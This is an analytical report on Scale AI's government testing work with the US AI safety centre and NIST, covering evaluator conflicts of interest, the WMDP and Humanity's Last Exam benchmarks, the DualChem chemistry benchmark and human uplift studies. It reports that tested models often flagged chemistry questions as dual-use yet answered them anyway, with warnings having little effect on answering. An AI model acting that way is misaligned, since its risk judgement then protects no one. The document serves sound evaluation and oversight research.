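Officials would need the model's full answers as well as the scores, and graders who could recognise mistakes, but even a small centre could do this. It would not help if Scale had left out the kinds of question that a customer's model gets wrong, so officials would also need a say in what the test covers.

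Scale also stresses that the test data are held out, but this guards against overfitting by developers, not against a biased evaluator.

The best reply is that testing capacity is scarce. Scale argued in 2025 that government testing infrastructure would be slow and expensive to build and would probably still not meet demand. The centre has a small budget and can hardly test everything itself. Outside evaluators also commonly take money from developers. OpenAI, for example, offers to pay all of its third-party testers, though some decline. Banning all such ties would exclude much of the available expertise. This is a good argument for using companies like Scale, but with published safeguards.

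Neither Scale nor NIST appears to have published the text of the CRADA or a conflict-of-interest policy for it. There is also no public rule that separates Scale's test writers from its data business or keeps results from Meta. OpenAI has disclosed more about its own testers. It published extracts from their contracts and said that it never makes payment depend on the results. The extracts show that testers need OpenAI's written approval before they publish, which is a significant restriction, though OpenAI has made it public.

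The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse (IAIEC)* proposed a body to accredit evaluators across the field and fund them independently. It argued that safety claims still rely entirely on tests by companies or by testers they choose. That is an overstatement, given CAISI's evaluations, but the objection clearly applies to a testing channel that developers enter voluntarily and whose results they can withhold. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* warned that badly designed outside assessment could protect AI companies more than people.

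### Testing by the government itself

In July 2026 NIST launched its own testing platform, Artificial Intelligence Technology Evaluation (AITE) (NIST, 2026). Outside organisations supply unpublished datasets and a task to perform on them, developers volunteer models, and NIST runs the tests in a closed environment, which keeps the data out of any model's training. In its road map for the platform, NIST (2026) described its role as that of a "neutral 3rd party". As a government laboratory, it has no shareholders and no training data to sell. It plans to publish a ranking that gives each eligible model's name, scores and their uncertainty, whereas Scale's 2025 channel left publication to the developer.

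AITE is still far from a replacement for Scale or CAISI. It started with three tests and results from a single model, though NIST hopes to reach hundreds of tasks. The first three involve image analysis in quantum science, genomics and public safety, so they don't test whether a model could help someone build a weapon. NIST's *AI Technology Evaluation (AITE)* explains that the agency's Information Technology Laboratory manages the platform. CAISI is a separate centre within NIST.

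But its design suggests a compromise. Scale could write the questions, and the government could run the tests and keep the results. Developers would not have to show unreleased models to Scale, and Scale could not grade its customers leniently. The OpenMined agreement might help, because it concerns ways to run a test while keeping the model, the questions or both confidential. The government would still have to pay for computing and staff, and check that the questions were good.

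Leadership of the centre had begun to shift towards the White House before October 2026. Reuters, relaying The Information, reported that about six months earlier Lutnick had invited Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, to help manage it. The CAISSI officials due to move to the White House would report to them. A White House official attributed the move to coordination problems with the Commerce Department. In October Trump also put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge of coordinating federal AI policy.

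Neither Scale nor the government has said who now receives Scale's test results. They presumably go first to staff at CAISI, which is still the partner in the CRADA. If the move goes ahead as reported, Kratsios and Cairncross will supervise some of the senior people who interpret the results. Scale's findings may then reach decision-makers faster, but the people who judge them will also be closer to an administration that wants American AI companies to succeed.

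## From SEAL's research to a government chemistry test

When Scale announced its agreement with AISI in February 2025, it cited SEAL's earlier research as its qualification. Two of the projects were large exams for language models, WMDP and Humanity's Last Exam. Others covered the safety of AI agents that browse the web and attacks on models by human testers over several turns of conversation. The exams are the closest precedents for DualChem, the chemistry test that Scale released under the agreement 20 months later.

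### The two exams

WMDP stands for Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy. The Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco non-profit, and Scale led the group of academics and technical consultants that published it in 2024. It has 3,668 multiple-choice questions: 1,273 on biology, 408 on chemistry and 1,987 on cybersecurity. A public exam on how to build a weapon would be dangerous, so the questions cover related knowledge that someone would need along the way. A model that has this knowledge probably has some of the dangerous knowledge too. Experts in each field wrote the questions, and at least two experts from different organisations checked them, according to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which used the chemistry part to assess a new model.

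Models have done well on WMDP for some time. In *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025), human experts scored 43.3% on the chemistry questions, and every model tested scored higher. The best, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, reached 79.4%. The *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) gives scores for four open models, from 65% to 77% in chemistry and from 78% to 86% in biology.

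A test loses its value once most models can answer most of its questions. In *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI*, Ellison, Lee and colleagues (2026) found that many tasks in such benchmarks no longer provide useful information about models' new capabilities, although the hardest tasks still separate the models. A low WMDP score may still show that a model lacks dangerous knowledge, but a high score no longer distinguishes a model from those that anyone can download.

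Scale and the Center for AI Safety created Humanity's Last Exam because existing exams were becoming too easy for AI models. It tests academic knowledge and reasoning, not whether a model is dangerous. *ChemArgus* (2026), a paper on chemistry testing, describes what appears to be this exam as having 2,500 short-answer and multiple-choice questions in more than 100 subjects, and reports that leading models scored below 10% at release. Scores were low partly because the organisers screened out questions that the leading models of the time could answer. The scores show how hard the exam was in early 2025, but they don't indicate how well current models perform.

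Scale used much of this method in its government work, again having experts write the questions and other experts review them. It also moved towards keeping questions private. The WMDP questions are public, and Humanity's Last Exam published most of its questions but held some back to detect overfitting. For the Pentagon's 2024 test and for DualChem, Scale chose held-out questions from the start.

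### Why a knowledge score is not enough

WMDP tests only whether a model has knowledge that could help someone do harm. For the model to help, it must also provide that knowledge, and the person must be able to act on it and have had no easy way to get the same help elsewhere.

Testers usually run WMDP by giving the model a question and its possible answers, then recording which answer the model rates as most probable. There is no conversation, so a model that would refuse the same question from a user can still get full marks. The *Beam Model Technical Report* acknowledges that WMDP does not assess whether a model would give hazardous help in an interactive setting, and pairs it with tests of refusal. *SciHazard* (2026), which introduces a rival benchmark, criticises WMDP and similar tests for measuring factual recall rather than realistic misuse.

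The comparison with human experts is another reason for caution. Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from 2024, scored 53.2% on the chemistry questions, ten points above the experts. The model probably scored higher because the exam rewards broad memory, not because it was a better chemist. An expert knows one area deeply and can also plan an experiment, carry it out and notice when it goes wrong.

### What DualChem asks

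Scale released DualChem on 28 October 2026. Fenkell told FedScoop that Scale had asked officials which area of national security to start with, and that they chose chemistry. CAISI and other government experts also influenced the test's scope and question categories, according to *Introducing DualChem* (Sehwag, 2026). Madhu Sehwag led the research at Scale.

The test has 600 questions on laboratory work, including molecular design, synthesis, purification, validation and information management. Chemists, most with advanced degrees, wrote the questions, and reviewers with doctoral-level expertise checked them. Scale avoided openly malicious requests. Each question could plausibly come from a student whose experiment has failed or from someone planning harm, and the same answer would help both.

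Leaving the purpose unstated imitates real use better than WMDP does, because a careful wrongdoer is unlikely to announce it. But it also limits what the test can show. Sehwag wrote that agencies need to know whether models "can recognize harmful intent". A question that fits an innocent purpose as well as a harmful one contains little evidence of intent, so a model can at most recognise that the information is risky.

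Scale ran about 30 models on the questions. The models averaged about 50% correct, and the best reached about 67%, which leaves room to tell stronger models apart as they appear. Sehwag gave only these rounded figures in the announcement and referred readers to Scale's paper, *DualChem: Measuring LLM Uplift and Dual-Use Risk Awareness in Chemistry*, and to a separate document for individual models' results. The announcement does not include the rules for marking answers right or wrong.

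Scale then looked at the models' judgement and found that they often identified a question as potentially dual-use but usually gave a substantive answer anyway. Sehwag told FedScoop that this was the most surprising result. The researchers had expected models to refuse high-risk, low-benefit questions more often than low-risk, high-benefit ones, but they found no such pattern.

It can be reasonable for a model to answer a question it has flagged. If most people who ask the question are students, refusing every time would do more harm to research than to criminals. The lack of a link between answers and risk is more troubling, because it suggests that the models' warnings have little influence on whether they answer. If a model answered 80% of the questions it flagged and 80% of those it didn't, its overall answer rate could be reasonable, but its ability to spot risk wouldn't protect anyone.

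The models' severity ratings also agreed only weakly with those of experts. How bad this is depends on how well the experts agreed with each other, which Sehwag did not report in the announcement, because disagreement among experts limits how well any model can do. If the reliability of the expert ratings is *R*, on a scale from 0 to 1, a model that perfectly matched the experts' shared view would have an expected correlation with their ratings of only √*R*. With a reliability of 0.5, that is about 0.71, so a correlation of 0.6 would be close to the best possible, though 0.3 would still be poor.

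### How much the scores can vary by chance

The 600 questions are a sample of all the questions that Scale's chemists could have written. With another 600 of the same kind, a model would score slightly differently. If *p* is the share it gets right and *n* is the number of questions, the 95% margin of error is approximately

1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*) / *n*) = 1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5 / 600) ≈ 0.04.

A model that scores 50% therefore has a margin of error of about four percentage points either way. This assumes that the questions are independent and that each answer is either right or wrong.

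The 17-point gap between the best model and the average is far too large for sampling error to explain. Picking the highest of 30 scores exaggerates the leader's ability, but by much less than 17 points. If all 30 models had a true score of 50% and independent errors, the highest score would average about 54%.

A two-point gap is harder to interpret. Suppose one model gets 312 questions right and another 300, which is 52% against 50%. Because both took the same test, the difference comes entirely from questions that only one of them got right. If there are 120 of these, split 66 to 54, chance could easily produce the difference. If there are only 30, split 21 to 9, the first model is probably better, since a split at least that uneven would occur by chance only about 4% of the time. An official who sees only the two percentages can't tell which case applies. Scale could solve this by giving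 agencies the results for each question.

The assumption of independence may well be wrong, because chemists often write several questions about one procedure, and a model that understands the procedure will tend to get them all right. If the 600 questions came in 60 groups of ten, with a correlation of 0.2 between answers in the same group, the margin would grow from four points to almost seven. The other assumption is less of a worry, because partial credit would usually reduce the margin. Scores between 0 and 1 vary less than scores that can only be 0 or 1.

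### Does DualChem measure uplift?

Sehwag told FedScoop that the team wanted to know how much uplift a novice could get from a language model. The scores of 30 models working alone don't measure that. Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) define human uplift studies as studies that measure AI's effect on human performance relative to a status quo, typically with a randomised controlled trial. In such a trial, researchers randomly assign people to work with or without the model, so that on average the two groups differ only in their access to it.

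Scale did compare people working with and without a language model. In Sehwag's account, participants with bachelor's degrees in chemistry scored about 32% on dual-use chemistry tasks without a model and about 48% with one. This gain of roughly 16 points is the part of the project that can properly be called "uplift". People with no training might gain more, because they have more to learn, or less, because they could not tell a good answer from a bad one.

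Sehwag did not report how many people took part, which matters more than the number of questions. If individual scores had a standard deviation of 15 points, the 95% margin on the difference between two groups of 20 people would be about ten points, so a gain of 16 points would be convincing. With five people in each group, the margin would be about 22 points and the gain could be luck. The announcement also does not explain how Scale assigned participants. If the same people worked first without the model and then with it, practice could account for some of the gain.

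The result also depends on what the unaided participants could use. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) defines material uplift as the gain over what a person could achieve with other public resources, such as a search engine or the scientific literature. If Scale's unaided group had no internet access, some of the 16 points may reflect help that a search engine would have provided. In their tests for biological weapons risk, Beam's testers used a more demanding baseline, a similar open model, and found no gain in the scale, sophistication or accessibility of harmful activity. A new model could therefore show large uplift over a search engine but none over a model that is already free to download, and a government deciding whether a release adds to the danger needs the second comparison.

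With help from a model, the graduates also scored close to the average for models working alone, 48% against about 50%. They may have done little more than copy the answers if they used an average model, and if they used one of the best, they scored well below what it could have scored alone. Either way, the figures suggest that the graduates' own knowledge added little to the model's, though this holds only if the graduates and the models answered questions of similar difficulty.

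Scale has published a clearer comparison in biology. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Scale's researchers and outside colleagues compared novices who had language models with novices who had only the internet, across eight sets of tasks relevant to biosecurity. Those with models were 4.16 times more accurate, with a 95% confidence interval from 2.63 to 6.87. Even the lower end of this wide interval is a large effect. Unlike the DualChem announcement, the paper states what resources the control group had.

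Even a good study of this kind measures only written answers. A 2025 trial in a biology laboratory found no clear uplift for novices. In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and colleagues (2026) reviewed the participants' conversations with the models and found that the models had frequently given incorrect advice, so the novices' lack of practical skill was not the only obstacle. They also found that models from 2026 gave more accurate advice, so the 2025 result may not hold for long. Chemistry has its own practical difficulties, and neither biology study shows how much a 16-point gain on written tasks would help someone in a laboratory.

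CAISSI is now working on guidance for such studies. On 24 November 2026, four weeks after DualChem's release, it asked for comments on a draft, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), where "SI" is the administration's abbreviation for super intelligence. Comments are open until 22 February 2027, so the text may still change. Scale could not have followed this draft, which came out after its test, but early in 2026 the centre had already issued separate draft guidance on benchmarks, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*. Separating the two subjects is sensible, and the distinction also applies to DualChem. Officials can run the 600 questions on a new model to learn how accurate it is and how readily it answers, but they will have to recruit people again to measure its uplift.

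The accuracy score can still help show when a study with human participants is worth running. Such studies are slow and expensive, while a benchmark can screen dozens of models quickly. If a new model scored 85%, well above the current best, that would be a good reason to pay for a study.

### The price of a private test

Fenkell told FedScoop that Scale keeps DualChem's questions private to prevent overfitting. Secrecy also matters because published expert answers to dual-use chemistry questions could help someone planning harm.

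But outsiders can't check the reference answers, and mistakes in them would distort the scores. Suppose 5% of DualChem's reference answers, or 30 of them, are wrong, and graders mark a model down whenever it answers one of those questions correctly. A model that can answer 70% of the questions would then score 66.5%, and one that can answer half would score 47.5%. The gap between them would shrink only from 20 points to 19, so errors of this kind could leave a ranking unchanged. But the scores would be too low, which matters if an agency sets a threshold above which a model needs extra safeguards. Adding more questions of the same quality would reduce the sampling error but wouldn't correct these low scores.

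Expert review makes such errors less likely, but Scale chose the reviewers. Government experts advised on the scope and question categories, but Sehwag did not say they checked the answers. CAISI's draft on benchmarks lists validity, transparency and reproducibility as the qualities that good practice should support. Keeping the test private helps with validity but makes transparency and reproducibility harder to achieve. The questions may not stay secret, because Scale has already put them to about 30 models.

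CAISI and Scale could open the test to scrutiny without publishing all of it. CAISI could ask chemists with no ties to Scale to answer a random sample of the questions, then compare their answers with the official ones. Scale could also retire some of the less sensitive questions each year and publish them with their reference answers and marking rules, so that any chemist could use them to judge the quality of the rest.
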